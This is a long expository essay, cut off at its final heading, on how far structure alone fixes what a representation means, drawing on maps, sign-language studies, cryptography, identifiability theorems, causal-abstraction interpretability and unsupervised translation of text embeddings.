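A reader who knows most of the rule for reading a Mercator map, but not all of it, can misjudge the sizes of places. On the globe, circles of latitude get shorter towards the poles, and the circle at latitude φ is cos φ times as long as the equator. A Mercator map draws them all the same width, which stretches the land at latitude φ from east to west by a factor of 1/cos φ. To keep small shapes correct, it also stretches the land from north to south by the same factor. Lengths therefore grow by a factor of 1/cos φ and areas by 1/cos² φ. At 60°, where cos φ is one half, lengths double and areas quadruple.

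On a Mercator world map, a round lake 10 km across near Helsinki, at about 60° north, appears as large as a round lake 20 km across on the equator. A reader who assumes that the whole map has one scale, as a street map does, will correctly judge that both lakes are round but wrongly conclude that they are the same size. She could not detect the mistake from the two circles alone.

The same habit would mislead her differently on a Gall-Peters map, which preserves relative areas instead. A round lake would appear twice as tall as it is wide at the equator, and twice as wide as it is tall at 60°. She would compare the two lakes' areas correctly but get both shapes wrong. A printed grid would offer a clue, because the lines of latitude spread apart towards the poles on a Mercator map and crowd together on a Gall-Peters map. But she could use it only if she knew that the lines stood for latitudes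 evenly spaced on the globe.

### Pictures

Greenberg thinks readers of maps rely more on symbolic conventions, while viewers of ordinary pictures rely more on the perceptual processes they use to see anything else. This makes the rules for pictures harder to write down. Goodman thought even perspective drawing was partly custom. Artists draw railway tracks converging into the distance. He argued that geometry requires them to draw telephone poles converging upwards as well, although poles drawn this way look wrong to us.

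*Follies of the perspective theorists 1*, an essay on Philip Steadman's website, replies that Goodman got the geometry wrong. To someone looking straight ahead, the poles appear vertical, and a picture with a horizontal line of sight should show them that way. They appear to converge only if the viewer looks up. This seems right, and it weakens the case for treating perspective as mere custom. But it also means that a viewer must assume a particular line of sight for the picture before she can tell from converging lines whether the poles themselves lean.

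Blumson argues that some ways of dividing a picture are better than others, in the same sense that some ways of dividing a sentence are. In "John loves Mary", for example, "loves Mary" is a proper part and "John loves" is not. Many philosophers hold instead that pictures have no grammar, because we can cut them up however we like. On their view, the left half of the *Mona Lisa* shows the left half of Lisa, but a different cut would have served as well. Blumson's simplest case is the chess diagram, because we can work out what any diagram represents from two colours, six kinds of figure and sixty-four squares. This example favours his claim because chess players designed the diagrams to work this way, and the claim is harder to assess for a portrait.

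### Codes that people share and codes that they don't

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explains conventions as solutions to coordination problems, where people want their actions to fit together and could achieve this in more than one way. On his account, people who keep to a convention expect one another to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. Paul Revere's lantern code, one of Greenberg's examples of a symbolic rule, fits this account. The code was "one if by land, two if by sea", but the reverse would have worked equally well. The person hanging the lanterns and the people watching for them each had reason to follow the code because they expected the other side to follow it.

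An outsider couldn't discover this convention by examining a lantern, but she could ask the people involved.

Drawing habits vary between groups. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*, cite a 2003 study by Wilson in which over 70% of children's drawings from Islamic countries in the Middle East showed people with rectangular torsos, compared with fewer than 4% of drawings from the United States, Australia, Europe and New Guinea. This is good evidence that children learn some of their drawing habits from the people around them, but it doesn't show that a child from Australia would fail to recognise a rectangular torso.

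Lewis's account can't cover vehicles inside a brain because expectations and intentions themselves depend on internal representations, as Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out. For internal representations, the mapping must come from something else, such as evolution and development in a brain or training in an artificial network.

A code that comes from training can still be arbitrary. If an engineer swaps two units in the middle of a trained network and moves all their connections with them, the network will give exactly the same outputs as before, so a different assignment of roles to units would have worked equally well. The code resembles a convention in this respect, but no community uses it, so an inspector can't ask anyone what it means.

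### Whether inner formats resemble outer ones

Researchers often compare inner representations with public ones when they talk about a language of thought, mental pictures or cognitive maps. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think these comparisons have narrowed the hypotheses people consider. One of their examples is a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who noted that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts, like sentences, have separable parts that the mind can recombine, and that neural networks, which lacked such parts, couldn't be a good model of thinking. But they had assumed that thoughts are structured like the sentences that express them. Putting a thought into words might instead involve translating it from a very different format. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani add that networks have since at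 least approximated this kind of recombination without explicit symbols or rules for combining them.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define a format by its "computational profile". The profile consists of inner constraints, which limit the values a vehicle can take, and outer constraints, which are the limits that one vehicle's value places on the values of others. They compare this to an action figure whose arms stop at only three positions (an inner constraint) and whose legs always move together (an outer one). Just as these limits determine what anyone can do with the toy, a computational profile determines which operations a system can perform on its representations. Other philosophers sort formats by the kind of content they carry or, much as Greenberg sorts signs, by the mapping from vehicles to contents.

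They apply the definition to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at particular spots. Many scientists describe these cells as part of a cognitive map. But cells that respond to neighbouring spots don't sit next to each other in the brain as neighbouring towns do on a map. They are related through their activity, since a cell for one location tends to activate cells for nearby locations, though only with some probability. These probabilities are the main part of the system's profile. There is also evidence that the system handles "distances" between abstract concepts, so place cells may not always represent places.

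This definition might be useful to an inspector because she could work out much of a profile without knowing what the cells represent. She could record which firing rates the later cells respond to differently, and how each cell's activity changes the odds that the others will fire. But if the same profile fits both physical locations and abstract concepts, she could describe the format correctly and still not know which of them a given firing pattern represents.

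Defenders of language-like formats have given up some of the claims under attack. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani themselves acknowledge that Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum no longer hold that the language of thought is the mind's only format, or that it should be modelled on natural language. They now rely more on experiments than on arguments like Fodor and Pylyshyn's. To explain how people keep track of moving objects, some theorists have posited a mental equivalent of the word "this" that stays attached to an object as its colour and shape change. E. J. Green and Quilty-Dunn similarly suggest thinking of it as a pointer, a standard device in computing. If they are right, a hypothesis can keep its language-like elements without relying on an analogy with speech.

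*Explicit and implicit properties in visual mental imagery* (2008), co-written by Stephen Kosslyn, compared how easily people detect obvious and less obvious properties of capital letters. The results were highly similar whether people saw the letters or only visualised them, which supports the view that we can reinterpret mental images much as we reinterpret things we see. This is stronger evidence about what people can do with their images than about whether anything in the brain is laid out like a letter, because representations with a different layout might allow the same judgements.

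Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani accept that public formats can suggest hypotheses. Female baboons, for example, keep track of a complicated ranking of families and of individuals within them. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has proposed that they represent it in something like a tree diagram. Moving one baboon in a tree changes her relation to all the others at once, whereas a list of sentences would need a separate correction for each pair. This seems a sensible way to use the comparison, because it gives researchers a testable claim about which changes a baboon should register easily.

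### Explicit for whom

The tree and the list could contain the same information, but some of it is easier to extract from the tree. David Kirsh has proposed that a representation encodes information more explicitly for a given creature when the creature needs less computation to extract it. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3,125" refer to the same number, but most people have to do some work to get it from the phrase. Someone who had memorised the powers of 5 would get it almost immediately, so the phrase would be more explicit for them.

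Kirsh contrasted this process view with a structural view, on which explicitness lies in the form of the representation itself. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes an intermediate position that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. It also tries to connect explicitness to psychological research, which it says both earlier views neglected.

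On Kirsh's view, an activation might be highly explicit for the next layer of a network, because that layer can use it in a single step, without being transparent to someone inspecting the network.

### Several formats in one language model

So far we have mostly assumed that a system has one format for an inspector to discover. Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against this assumption for transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. He finds several kinds of vehicle in them:

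- Before a transformer processes a text, software splits it into words or fragments and replaces each with a number. Mallory says that in some versions of this step the vehicles are "purely nominal", meaning that relations among them don't correspond to relations among their contents. Number 501 need not have anything to do with number 502.
- Directions in activation space can represent features of the text.
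- Distances between activations can also carry content. Parts of the network called attention heads compare the activations of different words by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, and the results affect how much information passes between the words.

Mallory thinks attention heads matter because a relation between two vehicles represents a relation between two things only if some operation uses it. He contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time and compresses what it has read into a single list of numbers. The vectors for two words might lie close together in such a network, but he says it has no operation that computes how they are related. In Kirsh's terms, attention makes explicit some information that would otherwise stay implicit.

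This leads Mallory to distinguish a medium from a format. The medium includes every way the vehicles can vary, and the format includes only the variations that the system's operations are sensitive to. In Goodman's example, line thickness belongs to the medium in both cases, but to the format only in the drawing. An inspector who finds that a network's activations are neatly ordered would therefore have to check whether any later step responds to that order.

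Corey Maley disagrees with part of this account, and Mallory has accepted one of his criticisms. Mallory originally required each vehicle in an orderly system to stand for a different thing. He now sees no reason to rule out redundancy, so he allows two vehicles to stand for the same thing as long as the mapping preserves the relevant relations. Maley and Mallory still disagree about whether structural representation differs in kind from analogue representation, in which the order among the vehicles mirrors an order among the things represented. Mallory says it does, because a system can have such an order without any operation that exploits it.

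Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model* that human language depends on "supralinear" formats, which have more structure than a simple sequence, and that the transformer architecture supports linear formats at best. This may not contradict Mallory, since a network could contain several kinds of vehicle without any having the structure Klein has in mind. If Mallory is right about distances, a probe that examines one word's activation at a time will miss any content carried by the relation between two activations.

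## How much content structure alone can fix

An inspector might learn every relation among a system's vehicles, including which states follow which, which lie close together, and which ones later steps compare. She could look for a part of the world with the same pattern of relations and conclude that the vehicles represent it. Whether she would be right depends on how many other parts of the world share that pattern. Philosophers, cryptographers and computer scientists have all worked on versions of this problem, and their answers depend heavily on what the inspector may assume beforehand.

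### Three states and a traffic light

Suppose a controller always cycles through three internal states, A, B and C, in that order. The inspector knows that they stand for the colours of a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green, but not which state stands for which colour. Here are three readings she might try.

| In the controller | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
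|---|---|---|---|
| State A | green | amber | amber |
| State B | amber | red | green |
| State C | red | green | red |
| One state comes just before another | comes just before | comes just before | "foreruns" |

Readings 1 and 2 both preserve every relation she has recorded. Whenever one state comes just before another, its colour comes just before the other's colour. Three states and three colours can pair up in six ways, and the order rules out three of them. It can't rule out the other three, because moving every colour the same number of places around the cycle leaves the order unchanged.

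A less symmetrical pattern would help. If the controller spends very little time in B, and the amber light stays on for much less time than the other two, only Reading 1 matches both the order and the durations. But to use the durations, the inspector has to assume that a state that lasts a short time represents a light that does too.

In Reading 3 she gives up assumptions of this kind. Amber never comes just before green, so this reading fits only if the order of the states stands for some other relation. We can say that one colour "foreruns" another if it would come just before it in a cycle with green and amber swapped. Then amber foreruns green, green foreruns red, and red foreruns amber, so Reading 3 preserves the pattern. If the inspector may invent relations like this one, all six pairings fit, and so would any other three things.

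The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of reality. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) traces that view to Russell's 1927 book. In mathematics a relation is a set of ordered pairs, and we can always choose pairs that copy a given pattern if there are enough things to pair. So, as Russell conceded, if we know only that some relation among the things in the world has a certain structure, we know only how many things there are.

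Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), applies a similar idea to language. For any one-to-one shuffling of all objects, we can reinterpret each name to refer to the shuffled counterpart of the thing it used to refer to, and each predicate to be true of the counterparts of the things it used to be true of. This changes no sentence's truth value. Putnam shows how "cat" could refer to cherries and "mat" to trees in some situations without changing whether "a cat is on a mat" is true. So even someone who knew the truth value of every sentence in a language couldn't deduce what its words refer to.

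Both arguments assume that no relation is a better candidate for a meaning than any other. David Lewis denied this in the 1980s, arguing against Putnam that some properties and relations are more natural than others and that words refer to the natural ones when they can. "Comes just before" would then be a better candidate than "foreruns". Other philosophers replied that causation picks out the right objects, since cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. His critics said this missed the point, because they had proposed that reference depends on causation itself, not on a theory containing the word "cause".

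The inspector can use causes without settling this dispute. Her own words already have meanings, at least for practical purposes, and she can switch the traffic light to red and see which state the controller enters. The permutation argument matters more to an inspector who has only the internal pattern and can't find out what it is connected to.

### Why a long message rarely has two readings

Codebreakers often succeed in that position. They have a text but no access to the sender, and many keys could in principle have produced it. But once they find a key that makes sense of an entire long text, they stop looking, because a long text rarely has two sensible readings. Daniel Dennett calls this the cryptographer's constraint, and he uses it to answer worries that minds might have many equally good interpretations. Rival interpretations are possible, but if it is hard to find one that makes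 sense of everything, we have little reason to expect a second.

Claude Shannon had already made the idea exact for codes in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout the message. There are 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes log<sub>2</sub>(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log<sub>2</sub>(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. English letters carry only about 1.5 bits each, since many combinations never occur, which leaves about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter.

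A wrong key turns the coded message into something close to a random string. For a message of *n* letters, the chance that this string happens to be plausible English is about 2<sup>−3.2*n*</sup>. With 2<sup>88.4</sup> keys to try, we should expect about 2<sup>88.4 − 3.2*n*</sup> wrong ones to produce plausible English. This number falls to one at what Shannon called the unicity distance:

*U* = *H*(*K*)/*D* = 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28 letters,

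where *H*(*K*) is the number of bits in the key and *D* is the redundancy per letter. At ten letters, nearly 10<sup>17</sup> wrong keys would pass, although many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. At forty letters, the expected number is about one in a trillion.

The redundancy is a property of English, and the codebreaker has to know about it. If the hidden message is a randomly generated password, *D* is zero and every key yields an equally likely password, so no amount of text is enough to identify the right one. Dennett's constraint therefore depends on the reader knowing which messages are likely.

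The codebreaker also has to know what kind of cipher the sender used. Suppose the sender shifts every letter by a new random amount. Each letter of the message then adds 4.7 bits to the key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the shortfall grows as the message gets longer. An inspector is in a similar position if she allows every possible semantic rule. More data won't help her rule out Putnam's shuffled readings, which make the same sentences true however many sentences there are. She rejects Reading 3 because she doesn't think traffic controllers represent which colours forerun which, an opinion she held before she started.

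### What training leaves open

Machine-learning researchers have hoped that a network trained on unlabelled data would learn a disentangled representation, in which different units encode different meaningful factors. With enough pictures of objects, for example, one unit might come to encode size and another brightness. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions about the data or the model.

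A simple case shows why. Suppose that size *s* and brightness *b* vary independently, and that each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define two mixed factors:

*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2.

*u* and *v* are also independent, and they follow the same bell curve as *s* and *b*. Since *s* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2, *u* and *v* also determine the picture. A network with one unit for *u* and another for *v* would account for the pictures exactly as well as a network with one unit for size and another for brightness. Locatello and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many such mixtures for any two or more independent factors, if the factors have a smooth distribution and the learner may use any model.

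With stronger assumptions, researchers can prove more. Independent component analysis, a long-established method, recovers the original factors, except for their order, sign and scale, if the factors are independent and combine linearly, and at most one of them follows a bell curve. Results like this are called identifiability theorems. Each one proves that any two models meeting its assumptions can differ only by a transformation of a certain class.

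Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved one that covers many language models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021). Such a model turns a text *x* into a vector *f*(*x*) and has a vector *g*(*y*) for every word *y* that might come next. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The argument goes roughly as follows:

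1. Suppose a second model, with vectors *f*′ and *g*′ of the same length, gives every next word the same probability as the first model, for every text.
2. For any word *y* and a fixed reference word *y*<sub>0</sub>, the two models then agree about how much likelier *y* is, so *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*<sub>0</sub>)) = *f*′(*x*) · (*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*<sub>0</sub>)).
3. If the vectors have *d* entries, choose *d* words whose difference vectors point in independent directions in both models. This gives *d* linear equations.
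4. Solving them gives *f*(*x*) = **A***f*′(*x*), where **A** is a single invertible matrix that works for every text.

So one model's vectors are a rotated, stretched or slanted version of the other's. A linear probe that finds a property in the first model has an exact counterpart in the second, because a linear transformation takes directions to directions. Individual units need not correspond, and two texts close together in one model may be further apart in the other. The theorem doesn't cover activations in earlier layers, and it assumes exactly equal probabilities, whereas separately trained networks match only approximately. Later identifiability theorems have the same form but change the assumptions and the class of transformations.

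These theorems concern whether two models have the same representation, and neither model's vectors are labeled. Roeder, Metz and Kingma's result still helps someone inspecting a language model, because the outputs are words she can read. She can see which directions make which words more likely, so she learns more than she could from the internal structure alone.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

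An inspector who can change a network's activations has much more evidence than one who only observes them. In a method called causal abstraction, researchers use such changes to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then change that part and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

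*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses the example of a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should complete the text with "Juana". One algorithm for this task has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. To test for this variable, a researcher copies the part of the activations matched to it from a run on another text, in which the first person named is the giver, into the run on the mango text. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

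The variable need not correspond to a set of units, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map. This is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations to new coordinates, some of which hold the variable. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

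Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves the task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
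- The network solves the task.

Ordinary language models at least roughly meet the first three conditions, and a large network can easily meet the fourth. The theorem works because each layer still contains the whole input. A powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from the input, then write back whatever activation gives the answer the algorithm requires. The researcher may therefore credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

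The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to complete texts like the one about the mango. But the researchers found maps with perfect accuracy for models of every size while the weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

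A smaller experiment shows how the choice of map can affect what a researcher concludes about a trained network. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to distinguish cases where both pairs match or neither does from cases where only one does. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but not with non-linear ones. The linear result alone would suggest that by that layer the network no longer held the separate comparisons in usable form.

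For one of the three algorithms tested on the pairs task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear ones were too small. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. However, the experiments measured accuracy on examples kept back from training, so the maps for untrained networks had at least learned something that held across similar texts.

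Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theorem is a stronger version of older philosophical "triviality arguments", including one Putnam published in 1988. These arguments were meant to show that simple theories of computation make almost every physical system implement almost every program. Requiring the right causes and effects was supposed to block them, but the theorem suggests that this isn't enough.

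Two tiny circuits for the pairs task illustrate the difficulty. The first circuit separately checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The second circuit checks the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, so it has no component for the second pair. But the missing result is easy to recover, because the second pair matches exactly when the second circuit's two stored values agree. A reversible change of variables therefore turns the second circuit into the first, although changing only one of the first circuit's variables might require rewiring several parts of the second.

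Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, and they say the same of neural networks. On their account, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow, and even a very complicated translation would in principle tell us how to control the system. But they don't think every such claim explains the system's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases or after further training. If a child who compares shapes and faces really uses the first circuit's algorithm, she should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down. They cite work in which linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as being asked about a price in Turkish lira.

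This seems a better test than accuracy on the original task, because we would have little reason to expect a map that computed the answers by itself to predict the network's behaviour on a different kind of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard also write that the required maps proved very hard to learn. That is true for the algorithm that stayed near 50%, but Sutter and colleagues learned maps for the others without much trouble.

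The two papers also differ on whether researchers can safely use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge such cases in small networks but know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable that way. If they are right, linear maps are a reasonable first choice for language models. But that would be an empirical fact about these models, which doesn't follow from the definition of causal abstraction.

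### Translating between two text models without a dictionary

The best evidence that structure can fix much of a representation's content comes from text embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a network computes for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. Search engines store embeddings in large databases. Different networks assign completely different vectors to the same passage, so you can't use one network to search a database built with another.

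A translation between two networks' embeddings is easy to learn from pairs of vectors for the same passages. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned one without any pairs. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings from an unknown network and wants to know what the documents were about. The attacker can't use that network but has another one, and knows the general type of the documents, such as English text.

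Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on two heaps of vectors, one from each network and each computed from a different million passages. The translator converts vectors from both networks to a shared intermediate space and then to either network's own space. Four pressures shape it during training:

- Other networks, called discriminators, try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
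- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own space should come out unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other network's space and back.
- Translation should preserve how similar each vector is to the others.

Jha and colleagues tested a translator by translating the vector for a new passage and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors in the other space belonged to the same passage. For comparison, they repeated the test with untranslated vectors.

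| Test | Correct with vec2vec | Correct with vectors unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Networks built on the same base model | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Networks built on different base models | 82–100% | 0% |
| Different base models, tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% | 0% |
| Different base models, medical records | 1–60% | 0% |
| To or from CLIP, trained partly on images | 0–72% | not applicable |

The result in the first row is no real achievement, because three of the five main networks were built on the same model, BERT, and their spaces were still similar enough to match passages without translation. The second row is remarkable because the vectors there had almost nothing in common when compared directly, and random guessing would be right about once in 8,000 attempts.

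The method was also fragile. When Jha and colleagues trained translators from fifteen random starting points, three reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed for networks with different base models, compared with fourteen for related networks. Their main results are the best of several attempts, but an attacker with no pairs to check against would need another way to recognise a good attempt. Removing any one of the main components they tested reduced accuracy to about zero. For one pair of networks, accuracy was 92% with a million vectors from the unknown network, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. This seems similar to Shannon's result that a text must reach a certain length before the key can be worked out from it, though nobody has measured the redundancy of an embedding space in his sense.

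Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, criticises vec2vec as expensive and unstable, and offers a simpler method that makes it clearer which structure does the work. It goes roughly like this:

1. Sort each network's vectors into 20 clusters of neighbours.
2. Measure how similar each cluster's centre is to every other centre in the same space.
3. Find the pairing of the two sets of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
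4. Use the paired clusters as landmarks to match individual vectors approximately.
5. Find the rotation (or reflection) that best carries the matched vectors onto each other, and improve it over many rounds.

The third step is the traffic-light problem with 20 states. Twenty clusters can pair up in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways, and the method relies on the similarities being irregular enough to single out one pairing, which they usually are in practice. Dar's method picked the right passage 96–100% of the time for every pair of networks, including the pairs on which vec2vec did worst. It used 60,000 sentences and ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. With 20 clusters, it often settled on a worse solution for one pair of networks, but using 30 mostly fixed this.

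Dar's results suggest that, once centred and scaled, two of these spaces differ by little more than a rotation. Rotations are a very small class compared with all the reversible maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. No theorem guarantees such a close match, since even Roeder, Metz and Kingma's result allows stretching and slanting.

The two spaces already had much in common before translation. The networks had all learned to place English texts by meaning. Both sets of passages came from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, so a topic that was common in one was common in the other. Dar explicitly assumes that the passages come from one underlying distribution, even if none of them appears in both sets. If one set contained recipes and the other tax law, there would be few matching clusters to find. The poor results on medical records come from a milder mismatch,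 because the translators had trained on matching sets and only the test material was unfamiliar.

Translation reveals what the documents said only because the attacker has the network that produced the second space. She can run that network on a phrase, such as the name of a disease, and check whether a translated vector lies near the result. Jha and colleagues also used a program that reconstructs text from vectors with the help of the known network. For some pairs of networks, the reconstructions leaked information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by a language model. The standard was low, because any leaked information counted. An email saying that an expense report was ready for approval came out as a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement, which is wrong in detail but would still interest an attacker.

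So vec2vec shows that someone who can read one network's vectors may be able to read another's without being told how they correspond. It doesn't show that a set of vectors reveals its meaning by itself. The known network provides detailed expectations about how the messages likely to be sent relate to one another, much as knowing English does for a codebreaker.

### Whether networks converge

Jha and colleagues think their method works because of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Jha and colleagues defend a stronger version for a narrower set of networks. They argue that the representations of networks with the same training objective and the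 same kind of data converge so closely that someone can learn to translate between them without paired examples.

If the broad hypothesis were true, an inspector could hope to read any good network by comparing it with one she already understood, even if the two had learned from different kinds of data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than many people have assumed. Huh and colleagues had compared image and text networks on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the image network and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the text network, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures.

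Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more pictures and captions to choose from. The average overlap between the lists of ten fell from 13.5% with 1,024 to 0.8% with 15 million, and at that size the nearest neighbour was the same only 0.1% of the time. In a small collection, both networks may pick the same poor match because there is nothing better. In a large one, each can find a sensible match, but the matches can differ because the networks organise cars differently. The image network might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the text network picks a caption about the same model of car seen from any angle.

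The overlap stayed about the same when Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists in proportion to the collection, to 1% of its size. They conclude that image and text networks match in broad categories but not in the finer arrangement within them. An inspector who used one network to read the other might correctly identify a vector as representing a car but be wrong about which car, or about whether the vector represents the make or the pose.

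Their results don't undermine vec2vec's performance on text. Networks trained on the same kind of data still agreed as the collection grew. Jha and colleagues' tests with CLIP fit this pattern. Translation to and from CLIP, the only network trained partly on images, worked much less well, and with two of the five text networks it hardly worked at all.

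## Experiments on people who read unfamiliar signs

Networks trained on similar text arrange it in similar ways, which lets a translator match them. People have far more in common, since they have similar bodies and senses and live among similar things. If a reader can ever understand a sign without having learned its code, this should be easiest when people read signs made by other people. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this with sign languages, pictures, invented noises and drawings.

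### Guessing what a sign means

Many signs in sign languages look like what they mean. Signs for eating, for example, usually show food moving to the mouth (Schiefner, Roelofsen and Sümer, 2026, *Iconicity and transparency in Dutch Sign Language*). In the 1970s, Edward Klima and Ursula Bellugi tested whether such resemblances help people who know no sign language. *Psycholinguistics and Iconicity*, by Dye, Woll and Baker, reports that Klima and Bellugi asked ten hearing non-signers to guess the meanings of 90 signs from American Sign Language (ASL) that translate directly into English. Only 9 of the signs got any correct guesses. A new group of non-signers then chose from five possible meanings for each sign and averaged 18.2% correct, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

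In the second result, most people chose correctly on 12 of the signs. Those signs alone add at least 6.7 percentage points to the average, so people can't have averaged more than about 13% on the other 78, which is worse than picking at random. Many of those 78 signs must have looked more like one of the wrong answers than like the right one.

Larger studies have had similar results. Sehyr and Emmorey (2019), in *The perceived mapping between form and meaning in American Sign Language*, had non-signers guess the meanings of 430 ASL signs, and 10% of the guesses were correct. Schiefner and colleagues had 140 Dutch speakers type guesses for 1,412 signs, in batches of about 100, with the signers' mouths blurred to prevent lip-reading. About nine people guessed at each sign, and 973 signs received no correct guesses. Free guessing has no fixed chance level, but someone naming meanings at random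 would almost never be right.

The Dutch figure somewhat overstates the failure, because the scoring accepted only exact matches, not synonyms. Still, people consistently got only the signs for "three", "four" and "cut" right. For "guitar", "belt" and "chin", a few people gave no usable answer, but everyone else was right.

Schiefner and colleagues also asked people how certain they were of each guess. More certain guesses tended to be more accurate, but certainty accounted for only 4% of the variation in how close the guesses came to the right meaning, so it was weak evidence that someone had understood a sign.

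### Links that people see afterwards

In a third task with the same signs, Klima and Bellugi told non-signers what each sign meant and asked how the sign was related to its meaning. The non-signers broadly agreed on the link for more than half the signs. These must include at least 37 signs whose meaning nobody in the first group had guessed.

Researchers call a sign translucent, as opposed to transparent, if people can see the connection between the sign and its meaning once they know the meaning. Seeing the connection is much easier than guessing the meaning. A hand moving on the cheek could fit many meanings, and a guesser has to find the right one, while someone who already knows the meaning only has to find one way the sign fits it.

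Someone who sees an unfamiliar sign may also find the wrong link between its form and its meaning. The ASL sign for "girl" touches the cheek, and many people in the study explained it by a girl's soft cheek. According to historical sources, it originally represented either bonnet strings or the curls that lay along girls' cheeks. Dye and colleagues point out that few girls wore bonnets by the 1970s, so people came up with a link that suited their own experience. Dye and colleagues also cite the British Sign Language sign for "milk", which resembles milking a cow by hand. Most adults can see the connection, but a young child in a city probably can't.

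When a researcher is inspecting a brain or a network, a colleague may suggest what an internal state represents. If the suggestion then seems obviously apt, she has learned at most that the state is translucent. She would have better evidence if several people who had not heard the suggestion independently reached the same interpretation.

Knowing a code can also make it seem more obvious than it is. Schiefner and colleagues asked people to rate how much each Dutch sign looked like its meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten deaf signers gave an average rating of 4.90, while Dutch and German non-signers both averaged 3.94. Once a model included the non-signers' ratings and other measures, adding the signers' ratings did not reliably improve its predictions of which signs outsiders would guess. Although ASL signers in Sehyr and Emmorey's study gave lower ratings than non-signers, it would be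 unwise to rely on a code's designers to judge whether strangers will understand it.

When non-signers guess a sign's meaning correctly, it is often because they would have made a similar sign themselves. In *Speakers' gestures predict the meaning and perception of iconicity in signs*, hearing people first acted out a set of concepts with their hands. Non-signers then guessed the meanings of signs more accurately when the signs fully or partly overlapped with those gestures. Deaf and hearing people converge on some gestures because they share knowledge of the concept and have the same hands to show it with, and non-signers rely on this common ground when they recognise such signs.

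### Pictures without lessons

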